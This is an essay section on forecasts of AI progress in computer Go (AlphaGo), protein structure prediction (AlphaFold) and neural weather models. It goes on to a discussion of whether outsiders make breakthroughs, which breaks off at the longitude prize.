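Weaker Go players start with extra stones on the board, so the handicap a program needs against a professional is a rough measure of its strength. The website computer-go.info, which lists the well-publicised games between humans and programs, has none against a professional on the full-size board in 2006 or 2007. The table shows a program's win with the fewest handicap stones in each later year.

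| Year | Program | Professional (grade) | Stones | Implied amateur grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba (4) | 7 | 0.8 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien (1) | 6 | 0.8 |
| 2010 | Zen | Ping-Chiang Chou (4) | 6 | 1.8 |
| 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi (6) | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya (9) | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida (9) | 4 | 5.5 |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda (9) | 4 | 5.5 |

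The last column uses the conversion from computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. On that scale, a top professional is rated 9, each professional grade is worth a third of a stone, and a handicap of n stones is worth n − ½.

Progress on this measure had indeed slowed. Programs gained nearly five grades between December 2008 and March 2012, and none in the next two years. In March 2015 Crazy Stone lost to the professional Chikun Cho with a three-stone handicap, while another program, DolBaram, beat him with four stones. Games without a handicap also suggested a slowdown. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur of grade 6, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015.

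These are single games on very different computers, and the professionals may not have tried their hardest. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that Zen beat a top professional with three stones in June 2013, which would count against a slowdown, but computer-go.info lists the opponent with a rank on an online server and no professional grade.

How long the remaining 3.5 grades would take depended on which years a forecaster extrapolated from. Programs would have needed about two and a half years at the pace of 2008–2012 and about four at the average pace of 2008–2014. At the pace of the last two of those years, they would never have got there. Coulom's forecast of ten years implies about one grade every three years, so he was expecting progress to recover somewhat.

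Faster computers alone would not have brought Go programs level with the best humans within ten years. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that making a Go program six times faster gained it about 260 points in the middle of the Elo scale, where a 260-point lead means winning about 82 per cent of games. The gains were smaller at higher ratings. On the scale that AlphaGo's developers later used, Crazy Stone had about 1,900 points and the best humans about 3,500. Even at 260 points per speed-up, closing that gap would take about six such speed-ups, or a computer nearly 50,000 times as fast. If speed doubled every two years, that would take more than thirty years.

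### What people predicted

In July 1997, two months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, *The New York Times* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go, as saying it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" (quoted in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*). The table compares his forecast with later ones. The last column gives the time from each forecast to March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

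| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | Perhaps 100 years or more | Nearly 19 years |
| 2007 | Feng-Hsiung Hsu, chief engineer of Deep Blue | Within 10 years | Over 8 years |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 4 years | About 5 years |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Maybe 10 years | Under 2 years |
| January 2015 | Michael Bowling, games researcher | At most 5 years | Just over 1 year |

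Hsu got the date right but the method wrong. He expected a faster version of the search that had won at chess to beat the best humans at Go, and thought Monte Carlo techniques would not "play a significant role". AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. Judged by date alone, Hsu would be the best forecaster of the five after Yamashita.

Yamashita made his forecast by extending the trend in program strength. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reported this forecast and Bowling's in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the match with Lee. AlphaGo's developers called their success "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away" (Silver, Huang and colleagues in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). Brundage objected that nobody had surveyed the experts properly and that several had expected it sooner. He added that games researchers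 had agreed about a year earlier that a concerted effort by a company such as Google could speed up progress.

If Coulom's estimate meant a one-in-ten chance of success each year, it implied about a 14 per cent chance within seventeen months, so the early success does not show that he was wrong.

Some Go enthusiasts doubted that computers would ever win. Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about the game, told *Wired* that people who knew the strength of professional players were "not so sure". A reader of the blog post asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). This was close to the method that won, but the reader said it would not match the best existing programs.

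Lee Sedol had much better information when he made his forecast. In January 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten a professional, he said he was "confident that I can win at least this time", according to AFP's *Game over* (2016). In February he predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1. His confidence was reasonable given AlphaGo's games from October, which he could study, but he could not see how much the program improved over the next five months.

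### Networks that predict moves

In December 2014, two teams independently published neural networks that predicted the moves of strong human players. A neural network is a program containing many numbers, which its makers adjust until its outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. Both teams used convolutional networks, which had recently transformed image recognition. These networks slide small filters, such as three points by three, across the board to detect local patterns. Further layers combine these patterns into larger ones, and the last layer outputs the probability that an expert would play at each of the 361 points.

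The neural network in Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) correctly predicted 41.1 per cent of moves in one collection of games and 44.4 per cent in another. The best earlier result they knew of was 41 per cent. They withheld the previous moves from the network so that it could not score well simply by choosing moves near the last stone. It usually beat GNU Go, a traditional program, and won some games against Fuego.

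Ten days later, a team from the University of Toronto and Google, including its London laboratory DeepMind, reported a stronger result. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on about 27 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the expert's move 55 per cent of the time. Strong Go programs managed 35 to 39 per cent, and Huang, a 6-dan amateur, scored about 52 per cent on a sample. The expert's move was among the network's top ten choices 94 per cent of the time.

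The team also let networks of different sizes play GNU Go, simply choosing the most probable move each time without looking ahead:

| Network | Correct predictions | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

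The smallest network in the table shows why specialists had given up on the idea. Programmers had tried networks and other move predictors on Go for twenty years, and the predictors scored 25 to 41 per cent and were nearly useless as players. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever, who later co-wrote the 55 per cent paper, reached 37 per cent by combining several small networks. Nothing in these results suggested that another ten or fifteen points would make a predictor a strong player.

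Coulom also knew the technique. His doctorate was on training neural networks by reinforcement learning to make simulated robots swim, and Crazy Stone already used a predictor with 35 per cent accuracy to guide its search. Unlike the chess players who kept looking at the familiar mate, he had used both methods and had some reason to prefer one.

### How AlphaGo combined the two

A good move predictor lets a program search fewer branches. If the program considers ten moves per turn instead of 250, looking four moves ahead means searching 10,000 sequences instead of about 4 billion. But it sometimes discards the right move. If its list of ten includes the expert move 94 per cent of the time at each step, it includes all four expert moves about 78 per cent of the time.

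AlphaGo handled this risk by discouraging unlikely moves without forbidding them. At each position it chose the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P the probability that the network gave it, and N and n count the simulations of the position and the move. After 100 simulations, an untried move with P = 0.4 gets a bonus of 4c, while one with P = 0.001 gets 0.01c. The program therefore tries the plausible move early and may never try the other. The older formula gives every untried move an infinite bonus, so the program has to try each of them at least once.

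Silver and colleagues called the move predictor a policy network. They first trained it on human games, where it predicted 57 per cent of moves correctly, and then trained it further by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The improved version beat the original in about 80 per cent of games.

The bigger novelty was the value network, which estimated from the board alone who would win, a judgment Go programmers had long thought impossible to automate. The developers trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game AlphaGo played against itself, because positions from the same game are so alike that a network trained on them tended to memorise the results. AlphaGo scored each position at the edge of its search tree by averaging the network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. A 60 per cent estimated chance of winning and a simulated loss gave a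 score of 0.3.

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which had shorter time limits. DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January 2016. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. On the scale used above, the best programs rose from about 5.5 to at least 9 in a year, after three years with no gain.

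### Insiders with an imported method

The AlphaGo paper's two lead authors, David Silver and Aja Huang, were computer Go specialists, although popular accounts sometimes present AlphaGo as the work of outsiders who ignored the specialists. Silver had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go at the University of Alberta and had published since 2007 with Sylvain Gelly, who co-wrote MoGo. Huang had written Erica, which won the full-board tournament at the 2010 Computer Olympiad. Coulom co-supervised his doctorate, and Huang then worked at Alberta with Martin Müller, who co-wrote *Go-bot, go*. In July 2014 Müller and his colleagues still expected programs to match grandmasters "eventually" by adding a little knowledge to random search.

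AlphaGo's method and resources came from outside computer Go. Deep convolutional networks had worked well on photographs, and Maddison and colleagues cited those results as their reason for trying them on Go. They trained each network on 50 graphics chips at once. According to Brundage, 15 to 20 people built AlphaGo, while other Go programs were typically built by one or two. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, though another page of computer-go.info gives 48 chips. Crazy Stone used fewer than 48 processors and no graphics chips.

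Brundage thought this hardware accounted for much of the jump. AlphaGo's rating ranged from about 2,200 on its smallest machine, which had one graphics chip, to well over 3,000 on its largest. The smallest version would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen, which had also adopted neural networks. Constantin (2017), in *Performance trends in AI*, noted from the same data that AlphaGo's rating rose by roughly equal steps each time its hardware doubled, so large gains needed exponentially more computing power.

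AlphaGo's makers were therefore outsiders in their methods at most, if at all, since Sutskever had tried neural networks on Go in 2008 and Silver had long worked on reinforcement learning. Clark and Storkey, machine-learning researchers at Edinburgh, were closer to being outsiders, but they did not build a champion-level program.

Secrecy explains little of Coulom's mistake. When he made his forecast in May 2014, DeepMind had barely begun working on Go and had no successful program to hide. It published its early network seven months later. DeepMind later kept Fan Hui's defeat secret, which made the announcement more sudden but could not have influenced Coulom's forecast.

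The main reason is that Coulom based his forecast on the progress of Monte Carlo tree search without deep networks, and that progress had slowed. But AlphaGo kept the tree search and replaced the parts that were holding it back, so the method was not a dead end.

### What the 2014 papers were worth

The December papers appeared ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and a specialist who read them closely had good reason to shorten a ten-year forecast. Playing strength rose steeply with the size of the network. Clark and Storkey wrote that they had not reached the limit of what larger networks could do, and Maddison and colleagues found that their network could still improve on its own training examples. Both teams also saw that the next step was to put the network inside a tree search, which the Google team had already tried.

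The results were less impressive than they look in hindsight, though. Without search, the 12-layer network won 47 per cent of its games against Pachi, a good Monte Carlo program, when Pachi simulated 10,000 games per move, but only 11 per cent when Pachi simulated 100,000. The second result puts Pachi about 360 Elo points ahead. Adding a search of 100,000 simulated games made the network about 330 points stronger, so by this rough comparison it was about level with Pachi on the same number of simulations. Pachi was weaker than Crazy Stone and Zen.

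There was reason to expect the new method to keep improving, though it had only caught up with a second-rank program and might have stalled there. A first attempt at it had reached a level that took Monte Carlo programs eight years, even with a crude search that often received the network's output too late to use it. The team also worked for a company that could afford far more computing power than any Go programmer had used.

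Bowling's estimate of at most five years, made a month after the papers appeared, seems about right given what was public. The papers did not justify predicting a win within the year, because neither contained a value network and AlphaGo would use more hardware than anyone outside Google could have assumed.

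## Were protein structure prediction and weather forecasting transformed by outsiders?

After AlphaGo, DeepMind built AlphaFold, which uses neural networks to predict the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. Soon afterwards, technology companies built neural networks that forecast the weather. Both relied on data that specialists had supplied. Popular accounts often present both as victories of outsiders over specialists, a description that fits the weather models better than AlphaFold.

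### The protein problem

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells. Each one is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, and is usually a few hundred links long. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence of amino acids should, in theory, fully determine the shape.

Biologists can read protein sequences cheaply from DNA, but measuring a protein's shape, for example by scattering X-rays from a crystal of it, can take years. As a result, public databases held about 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 measured structures, according to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020).

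Calculating a protein's shape looked hopeless at first. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ different shapes, so trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Yet some proteins fold within milliseconds. Levinthal's estimate rules out only a blind search. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) points out that a protein's energy falls steadily as it folds, which guides it towards its final shape. According to the paper, researchers spent decades looking for special folding pathways because they thought Levinthal had shown that proteins must have them.

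Since 1994 researchers have tested methods for predicting protein structure in a contest called CASP, which John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded. Every two years CASP's organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured but not made public, or are about to measure, so nobody can adjust a program to fit the answers. The organisers send out the sequences, and research groups usually have three weeks to return predicted shapes. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries took part.

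The main score, called GDT, runs from 0 to 100. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), an article by assessors of the 2020 contest, explains how it is calculated. A computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and an atom is one or two ångströms wide.) The score is the average of the four percentages. For example, if 50 per cent of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 70 per cent within 2, 85 per cent within 4 and 95 per cent within 8, the score is 75.

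A random shape scores about 20, and one with roughly the right fold scores about 50. Moult has said that scientists informally consider a score of about 90 competitive with experiment, because experimental measurements also contain errors.

### The plateau and the first AlphaFold

Programs did fairly well when a protein resembled one with a known shape, because they could use that shape as a template. The table gives the best team's median score on the hardest targets, which have no detectable resemblance to any known structure. The figures from 2016 onwards come from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) and DeepMind.

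| Contest | Best team's median score on the hardest targets |
|---|---|
| 2006–2014 | About 40 or lower |
| 2016 | About 40 |
| 2018 | Just under 60 (AlphaFold) |
| 2020 | 87.0 (AlphaFold 2) |

Kryshtafovych and colleagues give slightly different figures, above 60 for 2018 and about 85 for 2020, because they use the best prediction from any team for each protein.

The plateau ended because biologists learned to use evolution as evidence of a protein's structure. Related proteins in different species have similar shapes but somewhat different sequences. If two amino acids with opposite charges touch in the folded protein, a mutation that reverses one charge may make the protein work badly until a second mutation reverses the other. A biologist who lines up thousands of related sequences will see the two positions change together, which suggests they are close in space.

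Researchers proposed this method in 1994, but for years it barely worked, partly because two amino acids that both touch a third tend to change together even if they don't touch each other. Around 2011, several academic groups used better statistics to separate direct links from indirect ones. The new method needed many related sequences, which most of the hardest targets lacked, so scores hardly moved until 2016.

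Specialists also introduced deep neural networks to the problem. In 2016 Jinbo Xu, a computational biologist in Chicago, used convolutional networks, the kind that had just succeeded at Go, to clean up the statistical evidence about contacts. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the best program's precision in predicting contacts between distant parts of the chain rose from 26.7 per cent in 2014 to 74.4 per cent in 2018. For a protein of 200 amino acids, the assessors check the 40 such contacts that a program is most sure of, so the best program got about 11 right in 2014 and about 30 in 2018.

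DeepMind first entered the contest in 2018. Most programs predicted only whether two amino acids were in contact, meaning within 8 ångströms of each other. Like a new program of Xu's, AlphaFold predicted the distance between them. It also used the whole range of probabilities the network gave to different distances, whereas Xu's program kept only the likeliest distance. AlphaFold then scored any possible shape by adding up, over every pair of amino acids,

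−ln(P(d) / R(d))

where d is the distance between the pair in that shape, P(d) the probability the network gave to that distance, and R(d) the probability it would have for a typical pair equally far apart along the chain. If the network gives a distance a 60 per cent chance and the typical figure is 10 per cent, a shape with that distance scores −1.8 for the pair. If the network gives the distance only 2 per cent, the shape scores +1.6. A protein of 200 amino acids has 19,900 pairs. AlphaFold started with a rough shape and adjusted it step by step to lower the total.

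The method looks simple, but DeepMind's team found it late. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a structure-prediction researcher who also competed in 2018, wrote that December in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that specialists were so used to feeding contacts into a complicated folding program that few could see the program was unnecessary. By his account, DeepMind had tried such programs too, and discovered only halfway through the contest that simple adjustment worked as well.

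### What AlphaFold 2 changed

DeepMind rebuilt the system for the 2020 contest. AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 92.4 over all targets, with a typical error of about 1.6 ångströms. About two-thirds of the best models that year, nearly all of them AlphaFold 2's, were as accurate as could be expected given measurement error. Other groups made better predictions for only four targets.

Earlier programs gave their networks a table summarizing how strongly each pair of positions changed together across the related sequences. AlphaFold 2's network works on the sequences themselves, so it can use patterns that involve more than two positions and learn to ignore sequences that aren't really related.

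The new network also relies on attention instead of convolution. The small filters of a convolutional network suit Go, where stones mostly affect stones nearby, but two amino acids 150 places apart on a protein chain can touch. An attention network computes how relevant each item is to every other item, regardless of distance. If three items have relevance scores of 3, 1 and 0, the network raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training adjusts the numbers that produce the scores.

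AlphaFold 2 keeps a second table for pairs of amino acids and passes information back and forth between this table and the sequences. DeepMind's researchers built some geometry into the process. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A cannot be more than 11 from C. The network updates each pair using triangles like this one.

AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of the atoms directly, whereas the first AlphaFold's network predicted distances that a separate step turned into a shape. AlphaFold 2's training measures the error in the final shape and adjusts the whole network to reduce it. The network also estimates the accuracy of each part of its prediction.

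The academics had published some of these ideas. AlQuraishi and a group that included John Ingraham and Debora Marks had each built networks that took in a protein's sequence and produced its shape. AlQuraishi entered his in 2018 and it did poorly. He later thought he might have been wrong to make so little use of related sequences.

AlphaFold 2 still uses related sequences from databases, and some biologists object to calling it a solution because a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the accuracy of the best predictions for the hardest targets no longer depended on how many related sequences a protein had, though DeepMind's larger test found some loss of accuracy below about 30 sequences. AlphaFold 2 also predicts only a protein's final structure and doesn't explain how the protein folds into it.

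### What the specialists expected

AlQuraishi's forecasts are unusually useful because he wrote them down between the two contests. In December 2018 he calculated that the first AlphaFold had made about twice the usual progress between contests. If that pace continued, he thought the field might get the overall shape right for most proteins in two more contests, by 2022. But he saw no real reason to expect that without new ideas, and warned that the entry of a company like DeepMind into a field is a one-time event.

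After the 2020 contest he published a second essay, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, in which he wrote, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid." He had not expected most predictions to score above 90 until the late 2020s, and might have said such accuracy was impossible without simulating the physics.

His recorded forecast of four years therefore does not count as missing an imminent breakthrough, because four years is not remote. His forecast for fine detail was much less accurate, since he expected it to take about ten years and it took two, but he admitted that he had never written it down. He was recalling it after the event, as Hahn was at Farm Hall, so it is weaker evidence, though he had little reason to exaggerate a mistake he was confessing.

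AlQuraishi also noticed that the second-best team in 2020 scored about what his forecast implied. He had predicted the academic field's progress quite well, but DeepMind had moved faster. Simple extrapolation also did reasonably well. The best score on the hardest targets had risen by nearly 20 points between 2016 and 2018, and another rise of that size would have brought it to just under 80 in 2020, compared with AlphaFold 2's actual score of 87. But a forecaster in 2014 who extended the previous decade's flat trend would have had no reason to expect improvement.

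Many researchers believed that only physics could supply the last details. In 2008 the organisers of CASP added a contest for refining rough predictions because they assumed that methods based on data would never reach atomic accuracy. Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this assumption seemed wrong. No refinement program came close to the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 had reached without one.

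Other specialists left only reactions. In DeepMind's announcement of 30 November 2020, Moult recalled "wondering if we'd ever get there". Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate who had worked out the structure of part of the cell's protein-making machinery, said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". A protein researcher who wrote about the contest on Blopig, an Oxford research group's blog, agreed that nobody had expected it so soon. These remarks show surprise, but they give no dates, so we can't tell from them how wrong anyone's forecast was. DeepMind also chose which quotations to print in its announcement.

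AlQuraishi's next forecast was good. He said in December 2020 that the remaining problems, such as predicting how several proteins fit together, were now a matter of engineering. According to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*, predictions of protein complexes got the overall fold and contact surfaces right in 31 per cent of cases in 2020 and 90 per cent in 2022, largely because teams had built DeepMind's methods into their own programs.

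### Who built AlphaFold

In 2018, AlQuraishi called DeepMind "a complete outsider to the field" while attacking drug companies for neglecting basic research. He estimated that the team had about ten people, most of them experts in machine learning. "Outsider" is a fair description of the company, but it is less fair to the people on the team.

Senior, Evans and colleagues described the 2018 system in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*. Their coauthors included David Jones of University College London, a veteran of the field who in 2012 had published one of the improved statistical methods for finding contacts. John Jumper, a coauthor who went on to lead the work on AlphaFold 2, was also an insider. He had trained in physics and then worked at D. E. Shaw Research in New York, which simulates the motion of proteins on supercomputers. He received his doctorate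 in theoretical chemistry from the University of Chicago in 2017, for using machine learning to speed up simulations of protein folding. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and David Baker, a leading academic in protein design.

By 2020, specialists had been using deep learning on proteins for four years, so the method did not come from outside the field either. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say DeepMind's 2018 entry was built "very clearly and directly" on ideas from the CASP community, but they credit the company with new ideas of its own in 2020.

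DeepMind was more unusual in how it organised the work. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other contestants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but divided these among competing groups. Training AlphaFold 2 took the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks, a lot for a university laboratory but modest for a technology company. AlQuraishi blamed part of the field's slowness on the contest's two-year cycle, because groups kept their discoveries to themselves until the results came out. He thought that Xu's group and that of Yang Zhang, who came second in 2018, together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled the first AlphaFold.

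DeepMind could not have trained the system without the field's data. Biologists had been depositing structures in the public Protein Data Bank since 1971. If each cost about $100,000 to determine, a common estimate, the 170,000 structures cost about $17 billion in total. In its own announcement, CASP credited "the work of hundreds of researchers". The contest also gave DeepMind a clear target and gave everyone else a reason to believe the result.

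### Forecasting the weather

In weather forecasting, the established method was still improving. Meteorologists had been simulating the atmosphere on computers since 1950, and their forecasts had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

Such a forecast starts with observations from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites, which make millions a day but leave gaps. In a step called data assimilation, a computer combines the observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid. The physical model then solves the equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture to calculate how this state changes over time. It uses rough rules for anything smaller than a grid box, such as individual clouds. Finally, forecasters correct the output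 for known errors.

The model with the best record belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many European governments fund jointly.

In *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* (February 2021), Schultz, Betancourt and six colleagues at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany considered whether neural networks could replace this system. They wrote that it was "not inconceivable" that physical models would become obsolete one day, but that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. Some later papers quote the second phrase as if the breakthroughs were needed before neural networks could compete with physical models, but Schultz and colleagues were discussing the replacement of every step, including data assimilation, by one network that turns observations directly into forecasts.

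They criticised sceptics who had dismissed all neural networks after finding small, simple ones inadequate. Their own doubts rested on the difficulty of weather data. They thought no existing method could handle all the difficulties together, that a successful network would probably need some laws of physics built in, and that neural networks were far behind physical models at estimating the uncertainty of a forecast. They also said the field needed more shared data sets on which machine-learning researchers could compete.

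### The learned models

Other meteorologists were already trying to replace only the physical simulation. Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer of ECMWF published a simple attempt in 2018. Dale Durran, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Washington, described a more capable network in an October 2021 talk, summarised on the conference page as *Can deep learning replace current numerical weather prediction models?* (2021). The network forecast six variables in 12-hour steps, on a grid with points about 150 kilometres apart. ECMWF's forecasts for the week ahead were still much better.

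Progress then became very fast. Huawei released a preprint on Pangu-Weather in November 2022 and Google DeepMind released one on GraphCast the next month, both less than two years after the Jülich paper. In 2023, *Nature* published the Pangu-Weather paper and *Science* published the GraphCast paper.

Both networks take the current state of the atmosphere on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart and predict the state some hours later. They then repeat the process from that prediction. Errors build up with each step, so Huawei's researchers trained four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. To forecast 31 hours ahead, Pangu-Weather takes three steps, of 24, 6 and 1 hours, instead of 31 one-hour steps.

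GraphCast's developers compared it with ECMWF's main physical model on 69 combinations of variable and altitude, such as the temperature about five kilometres up, at 20 times up to ten days ahead. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that GraphCast was better on 90 per cent of these 1,380 comparisons and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Most of the exceptions were in the stratosphere. Pangu-Weather's margin was typical. Its error on a standard measure of the pressure pattern five days ahead was about 30 metres, compared with about 34 for ECMWF's model.

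The comparison favours the learned models in one respect, because they are trained to minimise the average squared error. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on either town A or town B, with equal chances. A forecast that names one town has a squared error of 0 when it is right and 20² + 20² = 800 when it is wrong, or 400 on average. A forecast of 10 millimetres for both towns always has a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200, which is half as large, even though the storm never rains on both towns. Learned models of this type therefore produce smooth maps that understate storms, especially for later days.

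Researchers soon dealt with much of this objection. In December 2024 Google DeepMind published GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts instead of one average. It beat ECMWF's set of 50 forecasts on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures, including measures that reward accurate probabilities. Schultz and colleagues had listed uncertainty among the weaknesses less than four years earlier.

### What the learned models still need

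The learned models depend on ECMWF at every stage. They trained on ERA5, a record of the atmosphere that ECMWF made by running one version of its data assimilation system over decades of old observations. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather used the years from 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 snapshots at six-hour intervals. Raw observations would have been far harder to learn from, since they have gaps and the instruments changed. ERA5 fills the gaps using the physics in ECMWF's model, so the networks learned much of that physics indirectly.

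Each new forecast also needs a starting state, which the data assimilation system produces using the physical model. If ECMWF switched off its physical model, GraphCast would soon lack reliable starting states.

ECMWF adopted the new method quickly. It began running its learned model, AIFS, as a regular service on 25 February 2025, alongside the physical one. It reported improvements of up to 20 per cent on some measures and about a thousandfold reduction in the energy needed to make a forecast. A version that estimates uncertainty followed in July. The American weather service introduced its own learned models in December 2025, including one adapted from GraphCast.

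The learned models are still worse than the physical ones in several ways. AIFS has a grid of about 28 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physical model, so it misses local detail. The American service reported that its new model predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones more accurately than the old one, but their strength less accurately.

Unprecedented weather is a more basic difficulty, because the networks learn from the past. Researchers including Pedram Hassanzadeh of the University of Chicago tested this by removing all strong tropical cyclones from an earlier weather network's training data and retraining it. The retrained network badly underestimated the strongest storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the network could still predict them there using what it had learned from other regions. This is somewhat reassuring, but only for kinds of weather that have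 already happened somewhere.

AI World's title counts one forecasting problem as solved. That is close to right for large-scale weather up to ten days ahead, if "solved" means matching or beating the physical simulation, but not for the whole system that Schultz and colleagues discussed. In 2025 a British-led team published Aardvark, a network that turns observations into forecasts without a physical model in between, and it beat the main American model on some variables. But Aardvark was also trained on ERA5, and in 2026 the major centres still use physical models to prepare the starting states for their forecasts.

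### How large were the surprises?

| Statement | Date | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlQuraishi on the overall shape of most proteins | December 2018 | 2022, if progress continued | 2020 |
| AlQuraishi on the fine detail of most proteins | Recalled in December 2020 | Late 2020s | 2020 |
| Schultz and colleagues on replacing the whole forecasting system | February 2021 | No date, but fundamental breakthroughs needed first | Simulation step matched in 2022; whole system not replaced by 2026 |

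Schultz and colleagues gave no date, so their error can't be measured in years. Their statement was cautious and remains true of what they were discussing, but they misjudged the order of events. They thought deep learning would be better suited to replacing the whole system at once than to replacing the physical model alone, because the model's grid belonged to the old way of working. The grid turned out to be a great help, since a series of complete maps at regular intervals is an ideal training set. The networks that first beat ECMWF also had little physics built in.

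The simulation step probably did not need any fundamental breakthrough. By February 2021 ERA5 was public, and machine-learning researchers had already published the general designs that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted. The remaining work was a great deal of engineering and computing. AlphaFold 2 needed more new ideas, so AlQuraishi had better reason to be surprised than a meteorologist did, even though he knew the method well and had watched DeepMind use it.

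The six researchers who built Pangu-Weather came from machine learning and had no record in meteorology, and GraphCast's team was mostly similar, so they fit the definition of outsiders much better than Jumper does. They could work without training in meteorology partly because meteorologists had already prepared the problem. In 2020, a group that included Dueben and the atmospheric scientist Stephan Rasp published WeatherBench, which reduced ERA5 to a convenient size and set standard tests. WeatherBench played part of the role in weather forecasting that CASP played in protein structure prediction, though its test answers were not secret.

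Researchers in both fields soon caught up. In the summer of 2021, Baker's group, which had started work before DeepMind released its code, published a protein structure prediction program nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. ECMWF was running an experimental version of its AI forecasting model, AIFS, in October 2023, a month before GraphCast appeared in *Science*.

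## Are outsiders more likely than insiders to make breakthroughs?

The first machine-learning weather models to match physics-based ones came mostly from teams with no record in meteorology, whereas AlphaFold's team included specialists in its field. A few famous cases can't show how much outsiders matter in general, so researchers have studied contests, citations and grant decisions.

Outsiders can produce a large share of breakthroughs even if each of their attempts is less likely to succeed than an insider's. Suppose insiders make 1,000 attempts and 2 per cent succeed, while outsiders make 5,000 attempts and 0.4 per cent succeed. Each group produces 20 breakthroughs, so a historian who collects only the successes will credit outsiders with half of them, even though an outsider's attempt is only a fifth as likely to succeed.

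In general, the outsiders' share of breakthroughs is

NₒPₒ / (NₒPₒ + NᵢPᵢ)

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the small letters stand for outsiders and insiders. Historians seldom know Nₒ, because outsiders who fail leave few records. If outsiders had made 20,000 attempts instead of 5,000, the same 20 breakthroughs would mean a success rate of 0.1 per cent.

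A forecaster needs to know both the number of attempts and the success rate, because small chances of success add up across many attempts, just as they do across many routes. If the attempts are independent, fifty outsiders with a 0.4 per cent chance each are about as likely to produce a success as ten insiders with a 2 per cent chance each.

The answer also depends on when one classifies people as outsiders or insiders. The Wright brothers were outsiders in 1899. By 1903 Wilbur had published two lectures on gliding, and the brothers probably knew more about wings than anyone with a degree.

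### Open contests

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. According to *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009), Isaac Newton, who advised the prize board, insisted that the answer had to come from astronomy. But in his evidence to Parliament, Newton listed a watch as a possible method, though he said that nobody had made one accurate enough. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem by building a clock that kept time on a ship. He was an outsider to astronomy but not to clockmaking. Many other people sent in proposals that failed, and we can't infer their chances from Harrison's success.

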